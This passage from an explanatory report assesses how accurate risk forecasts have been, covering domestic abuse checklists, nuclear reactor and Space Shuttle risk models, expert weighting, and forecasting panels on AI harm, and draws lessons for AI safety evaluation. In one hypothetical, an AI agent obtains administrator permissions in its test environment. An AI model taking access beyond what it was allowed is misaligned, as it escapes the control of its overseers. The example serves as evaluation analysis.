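| Women's own rating (143 women) | 0.737 (0.65 to 0.81) | 0.759 |
| Indian form, unweighted | 0.679 (0.57 to 0.78) | 0.804 |

The weighted form did best, with an AUC of 0.803. Out of 100 pairs of a victim and a non-victim, it would put about 80 in the right order, compared with 74 for the women's own ratings. But Sabri and colleagues chose the questions, set the weights and measured the accuracy on the same 150 women. Some of the 54 candidate questions will have matched the violence in this group by chance, which inflates the form's measured accuracy. The weights are also uncertain. The question about a partner who withholds food and other necessities had a relative risk of 10.32, but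 its confidence interval ran from 1.50 to 70.8, which is compatible with any weight from 1 to 4. The form would probably be less accurate on a new group of women.

The original Danger Assessment is a fairer comparison for the women's own judgement, because its developers had not fitted it to these women. The two did almost equally well (0.741 and 0.737), although each woman gave only a single number. The women were also at some disadvantage, because they were asked about being hurt at all, by a partner or in-laws, whereas the researchers scored their answers against choking and armed attacks by the partner.

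Even the weighted form's lead over the women's ratings is uncertain, because the intervals overlap. The difference could still be real, since both scores come from the same women, and comparing the scores woman by woman would be more informative. The weights may not matter much either. Before adjustment, counting the yes answers did worse than the women's ratings, but after adjustment it did almost as well as the weighted form. Adjusting for just three background facts made a large difference, which suggests that the ranking of methods is fragile in a sample of this size.

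The results were similar for violence by in-laws. A separate weighted form had an AUC of 0.764, compared with 0.683 for the women's own ratings, but the intervals again overlapped and only 30 women had suffered severe abuse.

The paper's positive predictive values are too high. At the recommended cut-off of 37.5 points, the partner form correctly flagged 91.4% of the women who suffered severe violence and wrongly flagged 42% of the others. That makes about 53 correct flags and 39 false alarms, so 58% of the flags were correct. Sabri and colleagues report 68.4%, which would be right if half of all the women had suffered severe violence. They report 68.7% for the in-law form, but the true share there was 20%, which gives a value of about 35%. The partner form's cut-off also flags 92 of the 150 women, so a shelter with ten places would still have to choose among them.

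Some individual questions also worked poorly in India, and only 12 of the original ones were kept. A partner's unemployment and his ownership of a weapon did not predict severe violence there, although both do in American research. Sabri and colleagues point out that few Indian households have guns and that killers use kitchen knives, fire or their hands. The original questionnaire as a whole still ranked the women reasonably well, so a checklist can remain useful in a new population even when several of its questions lose their predictive value.

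In *Risk Assessment Instruments for Intimate Partner Femicide*, Garcia-Vergara, Almeda and colleagues (2022) found 33 studies of eight instruments designed to predict killings or attempted killings of women by male partners. They judged the instruments' accuracy to be medium to high overall, but could not calculate an average because the studies reported such different statistics.

### Women's own predictions

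Earlier American research was more favourable to women's forecasts. Weisz, Tolman and Saunders (2000), in *Assessing the Risk of Severe Domestic Violence*, followed 177 survivors for four months and found that a woman's own prediction predicted severe violence better than any single risk factor. Heckert and Gondolf (2004) studied the partners of about 500 men in programmes for violent offenders and found that adding the women's perceptions to the usual risk factors helped predict repeated assaults.

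In Campbell's study of killings in several American cities, by contrast, nearly half of the murdered women had not recognised how much danger they were in. The researchers had to learn what the women had believed from relatives and friends, whose memories may have changed after the murder.

These findings are compatible. Weisz and colleagues asked whether women who expected violence suffered more of it than women who didn't. Campbell looked back from the worst outcomes, so that study shows how many victims had seen the danger but not how many women feared a murder that never happened. Women who recognise danger may also escape it. Suppose that 80 out of 100 women in lethal danger recognise it, and that their precautions cut their risk by three quarters. The 20 who don't would then account for half of the deaths, even though most of the women had judged the danger correctly. In a follow-up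 study, if a woman rates her risk at 9 out of 10 and then avoids violence by moving to her sister's house, her rating counts as a false alarm.

The evidence suggests that a woman's fear of her partner should raise the estimate of her risk whatever the checklist result, and that her lack of fear should not lower it by much. It doesn't quite support the claim in SafeLives' *Risk pathways and our position on DASH* (2025), a statement from a British domestic abuse charity, that victims are the best people to determine their own risk. Most instruments depend on the woman's answers anyway. The Danger Assessment asks whether she thinks her partner is capable of killing her, and in India severe violence was twice as common among the women who said yes.

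### The DASH form

The best evidence on a checklist in everyday use comes from the British police. Since 2009, police forces have used DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Honour-Based Violence), a form with 27 questions. An officer usually fills it in with the victim at the scene or soon afterwards and grades the risk of serious harm as standard, medium or high. Guidance suggests that 14 yes answers indicate high risk, but the officer can overrule the count, so DASH combines a checklist with expert judgement. A high grading can bring the case before a conference of several agencies, which draws up a safety plan.

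Turner, Medina and Brown (2019), in *Dashing Hopes?*, compared the gradings with later police records in a large metropolitan force. Their sample was 41,570 incidents between partners or former partners, one per couple, and included only couples with no other recorded incident in the previous two years. Serious harm, defined as a violent or sexual offence at least as severe as an assault with injury, followed within a year in 5.6% of cases.

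The officers' gradings were "little better than random". They graded only 3.7% of cases (about 1,540) as high risk, but serious harm followed in about 2,330. Even if every high grading had been right, the officers would have missed a third of the victims. A statistical model using the same DASH answers did better, as expected from Grove and colleagues' results, but only modestly. Individual questions were weak predictors at best.

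Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza (2022), in *Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment*, built models that were more accurate than the police gradings for every ethnic and socioeconomic group they examined, although accuracy still differed between groups. The DASH answers added practically nothing to the models.

Some high gradings may look wrong only because the police then protected the women. But more than 96% of cases never got a high grading, and within that group good answers should still have separated the dangerous cases from the safe ones.

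A more likely explanation is that the answers were poor. Turner, Medina and Brown suspect that the difficult encounter between officer and victim is to blame. They had to exclude about a fifth of otherwise suitable incidents because the answers to all 27 questions were "not known". In Aligarh, by contrast, trained researchers spent about an hour with each woman in a private place, and local health workers whom the women already knew helped with recruitment. A woman talking to a police officer in her hallway, perhaps with her partner in the next room, has good reasons to withhold information, and no rule for combining her answers can recover it.

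The two studies also measured later violence differently. Sabri and colleagues asked women about it, while the British researchers could count only what was reported to the police. Some of the apparent false alarms in Britain may therefore have been real attacks that nobody reported.

### British policy since the evidence came in

In November 2022 the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, introduced a replacement tool for frontline officers, the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment (DARA). Its *Police better equipped to spot controlling behaviour* (2022) reports that the pilot saw a 38% increase in the proportion of officers who reached the same decision as a domestic abuse expert. This is evidence that officers' decisions became more like the expert's. It would also be evidence of better forecasts if the expert's forecasts were good, but the figure doesn't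 show whether they were.

More than half of police forces still used the old form, DASH, in 2025, according to a BBC information request cited in Birmingham City University's *Expert warns DASH questionnaire only offers ‘snapshot’ of risks for domestic abuse* (2025). In August that year Jess Phillips, then the safeguarding minister, told the BBC that DASH "doesn't work" but would stay until there was a replacement, The Week's *Dash* reported.

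Ellen Miller, the head of SafeLives, said in The Star's *Exclusive-Britain reassesses 'flawed' domestic abuse risk tool* (2025) that the DASH form had saved many lives and that the problem was "police officers' values and behaviours". The article also describes a watchdog's report on the murder of Bethany Fields. The watchdog found that the officer who assessed her risk was inexperienced and lacked supervision, but it also questioned the form. The 2019 results partly support both explanations, because a statistical model using the officers' own forms beat the officers, but not by enough to suggest that better officers alone would solve the problem.

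No official decision to abolish DASH appears to have followed. Later in August, SafeLives said the Home office, the British interior ministry, had commissioned it to collect views on how agencies handle risk, not to rewrite the form. The Home Office promises a review of risk assessment in prisons and probation in its action plan *Freedom from violence and abuse volume 2*, published in December 2025. In *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools*, the National Police Chiefs' Council says that DARA remains the recommended tool for frontline officers and that AI models cannot yet replace the interview or professional judgement.

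### Does using an instrument reduce harm?

A good forecast prevents harm only if someone acts on it and the action works. In 2019, Turner, Medina and Brown knew of no evidence that DASH prevented crime. They cited American research suggesting that policing with risk tools may reduce offending, but also studies that cast doubt on whether predictions about individuals make policing more effective.

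The encouraging evidence comes mainly from Oklahoma, where Jill Messing, Campbell and colleagues evaluated a programme in which police officers asked women a short set of screening questions. If the answers indicated high danger, the officer phoned a domestic abuse advocate and encouraged the woman to talk to them. Women in the programme later reported less frequent and less severe violence than a comparison group. However, the researchers had not assigned the women at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Any benefit may also have come entirely from the phone call. A test of what the questions contributed would compare the programme with a version in which officers offered the call to everyone.

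Killings are too rare for most such tests. The Week reported 108 domestic homicides in England and Wales in the year to March 2024, an average of two or three for each of the 43 police forces. If a new checklist halved a force's domestic homicides, the force could not distinguish the improvement from luck in a single year. Even over ten years, it would be comparing 12 or 13 deaths with an expected total of about 25. Researchers therefore use less severe violence as a proxy outcome, as Sabri and colleagues did, and have to assume that what prevents an assault also prevents a murder.

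Sometimes the follow-up also doesn't happen. Ivybridge Today's *Police improve domestic abuse review process* describes about 8,000 notices that Devon and Cornwall Police filed in late 2025. Officers had initially assessed the risk in each case, but no specialist had done the second review. A better questionnaire would do little to help the women in these cases if nobody had time to read the results.

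By June 2026 the British government had announced domestic abuse specialists for the emergency control rooms of 17 police forces, where they review risk assessments and advise officers during calls. The Home Office's *Domestic abuse specialists embedded in 12 more 999 control rooms* cites early reports from forces of faster action and earlier identification of high-risk cases. These reports come from the organisations running the scheme and don't compare these control rooms with ones that have no specialist, so they are weak evidence that the scheme reduces violence.

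### What carries over to AI

The clearest difference between these studies and AI forecasting is the amount of data. One British police force supplied more than 2,000 cases of serious harm within a few years. The Indian study had 58, which was too few to establish whether the new questionnaire predicted harm better than the women themselves did. At most one AI incident has met the expert panel's threshold, so nobody can use past incidents to estimate how many points a checklist should give a model for being able to write malware.

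The weights would have to come from experts or from milder incidents. A checklist could still help, because the gain from consistency doesn't depend on outcome data. In the earlier example, the doctor would raise her correlation from 0.33 to 0.40 just by writing down her own average weights and applying them every time. An AI evaluator could do the same. If the weights are wrong, though, the checklist will repeat the error in every case, and nobody will notice without outcome data to check it against.

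AI systems also change much faster than marriages do. The Danger Assessment lost many of its questions when it moved from the United States to India, and an AI checklist faces a comparable change of setting whenever developers give models new tools or let them work unsupervised for longer. These changes also make "broken legs" more likely, meaning decisive facts that the checklist doesn't cover. For example, if an evaluator discovers that an agent has obtained administrator permissions in its test environment, and the checklist has no question about permissions, it would be foolish to follow the total score. But the research on clinicians is a reason to record each such exception and its justification, so that someone can later count how many were right.

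A frightened woman answering DASH questions in her hallway has reasons to leave things out. So does an AI developer answering questions about its own product, although its reasons are commercial. A checklist for AI models should therefore specify in advance how to score unanswered questions, because if blanks count as zero, a developer that tests nothing will look safest.

Agreement with experts can be measured immediately, so it will be a tempting way to validate such a checklist. DARA's 38% improvement was in agreement with experts. For AI, a similar result would show that less experienced evaluators can reproduce a specialist's judgement, which is useful when specialists are scarce. But agreement would rise just as much if the evaluators and the specialist made the same mistake.

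Asking the people at risk takes little effort, and in Aligarh one question did about as well as the original questionnaire. The women asked there had often lived with their partners for years and had seen how earlier quarrels ended. Staff at a hospital that installed an AI agent last month have no such history with it, although they know which wards could not cope without a working network.

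## How well did risk models predict accidents in nuclear power and spaceflight?

By 1975, American commercial reactors of the type then in use had run for a combined total of about 200 years (200 reactor-years) without a core melt, an accident in which the fuel overheats and melts. By the rule of three, this record only put the chance of a melt below about 1.5% per reactor-year. That bound was too loose for a country planning 100 reactors, so engineers calculated an estimate from the failure rates of pumps, valves and people. NASA assessed the risk of the Space Shuttle as a whole only qualitatively until it lost a Shuttle, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*. Both fields have since had enough accidents for a rough check of the estimates.

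### Fault trees and event trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with an unwanted result, such as a pump that delivers no water, and works back to its causes. If any one cause is enough to produce that result, the analyst adds the causes' probabilities, which is nearly exact when they are small. If several causes must occur together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities.

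Suppose that a reactor has a burst pipe once in 100 years and two backup pumps, either of which can cool the core. Each pump fails if its motor is broken (0.4%), its valve is stuck (0.3%) or a technician has left it switched off (0.3%), so the fault tree gives a 1% chance of failure. If the pumps fail independently, the event tree gives

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one core melt in a million years. Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a shared cause, such as a technician who switches off both pumps. The chance that both fail is then 0.001 from the shared cause plus about 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00008 from separate faults. Multiplied by the chance of a burst pipe, this makes one melt in about 93,000 years.

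The risk of both pumps failing is 11 times higher than if they failed independently. Each pump still fails 1% of the time, so testing the pumps one by one would not reveal the mistake of assuming independence. If everything that stopped one pump also stopped the other, the risk would be 100 times higher. Engineers call failures that share a cause common-cause failures.

### The Reactor Safety Study

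The first full analysis of this kind was the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed 60 people over three years. They used event trees to define thousands of accident paths, and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail, including systems that had never failed as a whole. They put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 a year for 100 reactors. They gave their accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, so the range for a core melt was 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year.

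Earlier estimates had come from expert judgement. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 report on an accident that could kill 3,400 people. After polling experts, the Atomic Energy Commission put the probability of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. The 1975 study put the probability of its own worst case, which involved 3,300 early deaths, at about one in a billion. The two events differ somewhat, because the later one also required unfavourable weather and many people nearby. No reactor accident has killed that many people within a year, so the record doesn't show which estimate was better.

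The sponsors also had an interest in the result. NRC historian Thomas Wellock writes in *The Reactor Safety Study* that some Atomic Energy Commission officials wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe. The executive summary of the study itself compared the risk of a deadly reactor accident to that of a meteor strike.

The NRC then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but were certain that its error bounds were too narrow. The study did not account for operators improvising during an accident, which raised the estimate. It also handled common-cause failures poorly, which probably lowered it. The reviewers were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added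 almost nothing to the risk, and they found it very hard to follow any single calculation through the study.

The electricity industry was more confident. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on work for the industry's research institute, argued that the study's results were most likely quite pessimistic and, if too optimistic, were off by a factor of less than 4.

About 15 years after the original study, the NRC analysed five plants in a new one, NUREG-1150. Two of them, Surry and Peach Bottom, had also been in the original study. Their median estimates of core-damage frequency had fallen, but the new report's *Perspectives and Uses* notes considerable overlap between the old and new ranges. At each of the five plants, the 95th percentile was 10 to 100 times the 5th percentile. The 1975 range had covered a factor of 25, so the new ranges were not clearly wider,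 despite Lewis's criticism.

Two changes moved Surry's estimate in opposite directions. Analysts had learned that the seals on the coolant pumps could fail, which raised the estimated frequency of small leaks tenfold. The plant had also connected the cooling systems of its two reactors so that each could help the other, and the overall estimate fell. An analyst in 1975 could not have included a type of failure that nobody had recognised. The NRC therefore advised caution with any core-damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because the analysis might have left something out.

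### Predictions and accidents

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares the 1975 prediction with worldwide experience. It counts three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011), in about 15,000 reactor-years. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. The ratio changes if one counts the five reactors that melted in these accidents, or only the roughly 4,000 reactor-years of American operation, as the last two rows of the table show.

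| What is counted | Events | Reactor-years | Rate | Ratio to prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Accidents up to Chernobyl | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
| Accidents from causes in the model | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |
| Melted reactors worldwide | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 |
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | about 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 5 |

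Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the true risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the prediction. The upper figure is probably too high, because accidents look more frequent when the period counted ends just after one. They also note that only Fukushima came from a risk modelled in the study that made the prediction. They blame Three Mile Island mainly on poor control room instruments, and Chernobyl on operators' actions that risk analysts did not yet model. If only Fukushima counts, the prediction was nearly right. But a forecast of all core melts should also be judged on the causes it left out, because people living near a reactor need protection from those too.

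Chernobyl is disputed for another reason, which is that the 1975 study covered only American light-water reactors and Chernobyl was a Soviet design cooled by water but moderated by graphite. A count that excludes it should also exclude the operating years of every other reactor type the study did not cover. A broader count might instead add partial meltdowns at early reactors, such as the one in 1966 at Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit.

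At Fukushima, one tsunami led to three core meltdowns, so the total depends on whether one counts accidents or reactors. The meltdowns were not independent events, but the study counted individual reactors, and a government that wants to know how many reactors it may lose should count all three.

With so few accidents, chance could explain some of the gap. If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000, there would have been a 4% chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, and an 18% chance of at least one in the United States. The observed worldwide rate of 1 in 5,000 is just within the study's stated range. The central estimate was probably too low, but by a factor of ten at most on any of these counts, which is fairly good for an event that had never happened in a commercial plant of this kind.

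### The Space Shuttle

NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights: Challenger on the 25th flight, in 1986, and Columbia in 2003. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA would expect to lose one Shuttle in about 300 years of daily launches.

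A range safety officer had more simply counted past failures of solid-fuel rockets. Out of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care could bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two solid boosters, so its chance of a booster failure on each launch was about double these rates.

| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights |
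|---|---|---|
| Management | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Working engineers | about 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| Mature rockets, two boosters | 1 in 25 | 5.4 |
| Carefully built rockets, two boosters | about 1 in 50 | 2.7 |
| NASA's limited risk model of 1998 | 1 in 234 | 0.6 |
| Actual losses | 1 in 68 | 2 |

If NASA management had been right, the chance of two or more Shuttle losses would have been about one in a million. In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, a NASA official gave the agency's estimate before Challenger as 1 in 10,000. With that less extreme figure, the chance would still have been only about 1 in 11,000. Both estimates were clearly wrong. According to Feynman, NASA officials rejected the rocket records because the Shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". This reasoning confuses how safe a crewed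 vehicle should be with how safe it is.

Officials also misread near misses. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the boosters, in one case to a third of an O-ring's radius. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because a ring in a test had failed only when cut one full radius deep. Feynman replied that a bridge has no safety factor if an ordinary load cracks a beam a third of the way through. The designers had not expected the O-rings to erode at all. A mathematical model of the erosion did not help, because it was a curve fitted to scattered data, with some points at twice or half the predicted value.

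After both Shuttle accidents, NASA used its most complete risk model to estimate the risk of earlier flights. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights and fell sharply only after accidents had revealed its main causes. Orr (2015) summarises the results as a risk of 1 in 12 on the first flight and 1 in 90 by 2011. These estimates draw on what NASA learned from the accidents, and they may be too high. NASA completed its first 24 flights without a loss, which would have had only a 12% chance of happening if the risk was 1 in 12 per flight.

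Benjamin and colleagues used the same results to estimate what a detailed model would have predicted without knowledge of the two accidents. Just before the Challenger accident in 1986, it would have estimated only a fifth of the retrospective risk, though this would still have been far more accurate than management's estimate.

New rockets generally fail more often on their early flights than risk models predict, according to Cross and Vesely's *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*. The models typically describe a mature vehicle whose early faults engineers have already found and fixed. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the initial risk was about 10 times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets and 3 times for the American Atlas. The initial and known risks were about equal for Delta, because its designers had replaced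 the unreliable parts of an older rocket, Thor.

### Did the people closest to the hazard know best?

Engineers estimated the Shuttle's risk much more accurately than management did, but those who worked closely with the hardware did not always agree or give high estimates. For the main engines, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Rocketdyne's engineers knew the engines well, but they worked for the company that sold them.

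Feynman made his own estimate from test records. The shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, with only three of those failures in the second half of that time. He guessed that there would be at least one more unexpected failure in the next 250,000 seconds. Since each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, this gives a failure probability of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting problems engineers already knew about.

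No main engine destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights. This outcome was almost certain at Rocketdyne's estimated failure rate and had a 64% chance at Marshall's, so it is weak evidence about which group was right. The two Shuttle losses don't show which of the better estimates for the whole vehicle was right either. The chance of exactly two losses in 135 flights is 24% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100 and 25% if it is 1 in 50. The Shuttle also changed after each accident, so there was no single risk to estimate.

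Hindsight may also have influenced the engineers' figure, because the commission interviewed them after Challenger, when they already knew that one Shuttle had been lost in 25 flights. The next 110 flights are a fairer test. One ended in a loss, which is close to the engineers' 1 in 100, but a single accident is weak evidence. An engineer could also give the right total without having foreseen that a piece of insulating foam would destroy Columbia. The strongest conclusion is that management's estimate was too low by a factor of more than 1,000. Feynman suggested that managers either wanted to reassure the government and secure funding or had failed to communicate with their own engineers.

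### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Risk models also need experts to estimate numbers that nobody has measured. For NUREG-1150, the NRC used formal elicitation to turn experts' opinions about the most uncertain parts of the analysis into probability distributions. Combining these opinions is a problem when experts disagree as much as the Shuttle engineers did, because a simple average gives the best and worst judges the same weight.

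The statistician Roger Cooke proposed testing the experts first. In his "classical model", each expert answers about ten "seed" questions from their own field, whose true answers are already known or become known later (Cooke and Colson 2015, *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*). An expert on pumps might estimate how many pumps of a certain type failed last year. For each quantity, the expert usually gives a median and a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

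The model then scores each expert on calibration and informativeness. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* defines the calibration score as a p-value, which is roughly the probability of a mismatch at least as bad as the observed one if the expert's stated probabilities were correct. Narrower ranges get a higher informativeness score. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts with very poor calibration may get no weight.

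Suppose two experts each give a median and a range for ten seed questions. For the first expert, one true answer falls below the range, four between its lower end and the median, five between the median and its upper end, and none above the range. This is close to the ideal and gives a calibration score of 0.68. For the second expert, three true answers fall below the range, two on each side of the median within it, and three above it, which gives a score of only 0.002. Even if the second expert's ranges were twice as informative, the first expert would get nearly 200 times the weight.

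Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested the method on 33 professional studies. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 of them when they used the same seed questions to set the weights and measure the results. This overlap can inflate results, as it did for the Indian version of the Danger Assessment, so they also set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and scored the forecasts on the rest. Performance weights then did better in 26 of the 33 studies, judged by the product of calibration and informativeness. The combined forecasts were about twice as informative as those with equal weights, but less well calibrated.

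Whether that is an improvement depends on the use. For a reactor or a Shuttle, a narrow range that misses the truth can be worse than a wide one that includes it, and Lewis and colleagues had criticised overly narrow ranges. The tests are also small, since with ten seed questions each split leaves only two for checking the forecast. Critics have questioned whether an expert who does well on one set of questions will do well on another. Cooke, who devised the method, helped to test it, so independent tests would be more convincing.

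The hardest objection to answer is that seed questions test experts on quantities with known values, while the values of the quantities that matter usually stay unknown. An expert may estimate last year's pump failures very well and still be unable to estimate how often an earthquake will disable every pump at once. Seed questions can reveal overconfidence, but they can't confirm a probability of 1 in 20,000.

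### Finding weak points

Risk models have been better at finding weaknesses than at estimating the total probability of an accident. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to core-melt risk. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. Six months later, a small leak and operators' mistakes led to the core melt at Three Mile Island. The NRC had only just disavowed the study's executive summary, but the accident revived interest in the study's methods. By 1982, the agency's chairman considered them important for licensing and setting research priorities.

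This success fits with the view that the study left out the cause of Three Mile Island. Its trees included the right type of accident, but not the misleading instruments that made this one so hard to control. A warning about small leaks could still have led to better training, even if their estimated probability was wrong.

NUREG-1150 was useful in the same way. It found that losing all alternating-current power, including the backup generators, accounted for a large share of the core-damage risk at the two boiling-water reactors it covered. This kind of power loss happened at Fukushima, which also had boiling-water reactors, although the cause was a tsunami. At Peach Bottom, the analysts credited a maintenance programme with cutting the failure rate of the diesel generators by a factor of ten. Other plants can use this result to decide where to spend money.

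A risk model can rank faults correctly even if its estimate of total risk is wrong. If every estimate is four times too low, for example, the most dangerous fault is still at the top of the list. But the list omits any fault that nobody has thought of, and different analysts may make different errors. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the industry's risk studies, found that some events were reportedly 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at the Callaway plant in Missouri than at Wolf Creek in Kansas, although the two plants were built as twins. Differences in operation may explain part of this gap, but its size makes it hard to trust a comparison between either plant's total risk estimate and a fixed safety limit.

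Lewis and colleagues advised against using such models to estimate absolute probabilities unless there were enough data and a way to quantify the uncertainty. Touzet and colleagues, who adapt fault and event trees to AI, suggest that regulators could compare developers' results with fixed limits on tolerable risk. That comparison would depend on the total risk estimates being accurate.

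## How accurate have panels of experts, forecasters and language models been about AI?

Nobody can score the expert panel's 62% until a severe incident happens or 2050 ends. But forecasters have also answered smaller questions about AI, and some of the outcomes are now known. The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some questions were about the next few years and others about human extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of them had an answer, and the institute reports the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

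### The 2022 tournament

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
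| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. This overstates their advantage, because all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so the superforecasters made closer to one mistake than four.

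The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also overestimated carbon capture from the air by a factor of 60, compared with 32 for the superforecasters. Experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but this made them more accurate only on AI. The AI experts' lead may therefore come from a general confidence in new technology as much as from knowing more about AI.

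Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, possibly enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

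The institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. This makes the result a poor guide to severe incidents. If the true chance of one is 4% a year, there is an 88% chance of none in three years. Always predicting "no incident" would then earn a perfect Brier score, and correctly forecasting 4% would earn a slightly worse one. The other rule doesn't help either, because a record with at most one event has no trend to extend. Taking a median is more likely to help with severe incidents because it cancels out individual errors, but it doesn't correct errors that everyone shares, such as underestimating AI.

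Such an error would have a fairly small effect compared with the disagreements between forecasters on the same subject, which can exceed a factor of 100. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The experts' overall figure was 2%, which corresponds to a weight of one quarter on the rapid scenario, although this ignores scenarios in between and medians don't combine exactly. An expert who then learned that slow and rapid progress were equally likely would go from 2% to 3%.

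The most accurate short-term forecasters did not agree about long-term risk. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of each risk by 2100. With 169 participants, a correlation below about 0.15 would not be statistically significant, so a weak link could still exist. But a good record of predicting benchmark scores is currently no reason to prefer one person's estimate of catastrophe over another's.

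The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is about the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, which both groups predicted would be about two. Predicting that number is much closer to forecasting severe harm than predicting a test score is.

### The expert panel of 2026

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answers new questions every few months. In the wave of 19 May to 10 June 2026, superforecasters gave a 70% chance that an event meeting the panel's threshold would occur by the end of 2050, while experts gave 62% and the public 35%. Respondents most often expected AI to introduce an error into critical infrastructure, or a cyberattack. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

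The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the event would happen, assuming that it does. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and even odds that it would come by 2035. For the experts, this implies

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 15% by 2031

0.62 × 0.50 = 31% by 2035.

These products are only approximate, because the panelist with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Spread over the years, they come to about 3% a year until the end of 2031, 5% a year from 2032 to 2035 and 4% a year after that. The experts apparently don't expect the danger to keep rising as AI improves. They may think defences will improve too, or they may just have given round numbers.

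We can check some of the panel's other forecasts much sooner. Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert predicts losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. If losses keep growing at the same rate as in the last three years, they will reach about $87 billion. Fast growth often slows down, but simple extrapolation did well in the tournament, so the panel's forecasts may be too low again.

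Another question shows how much a forecaster's score can depend on wording. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released them. A panelist who had correctly expected the government to step in that summer would still have lost points.

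### A condition that came true early

Most forecasts of severe harm can't be checked against an outcome, but a conditional forecast ("if A happens, the risk of B is x") can be checked in part, because A may happen long before B. The best example so far is a 2025 study of biological risk, which the institute summarises in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

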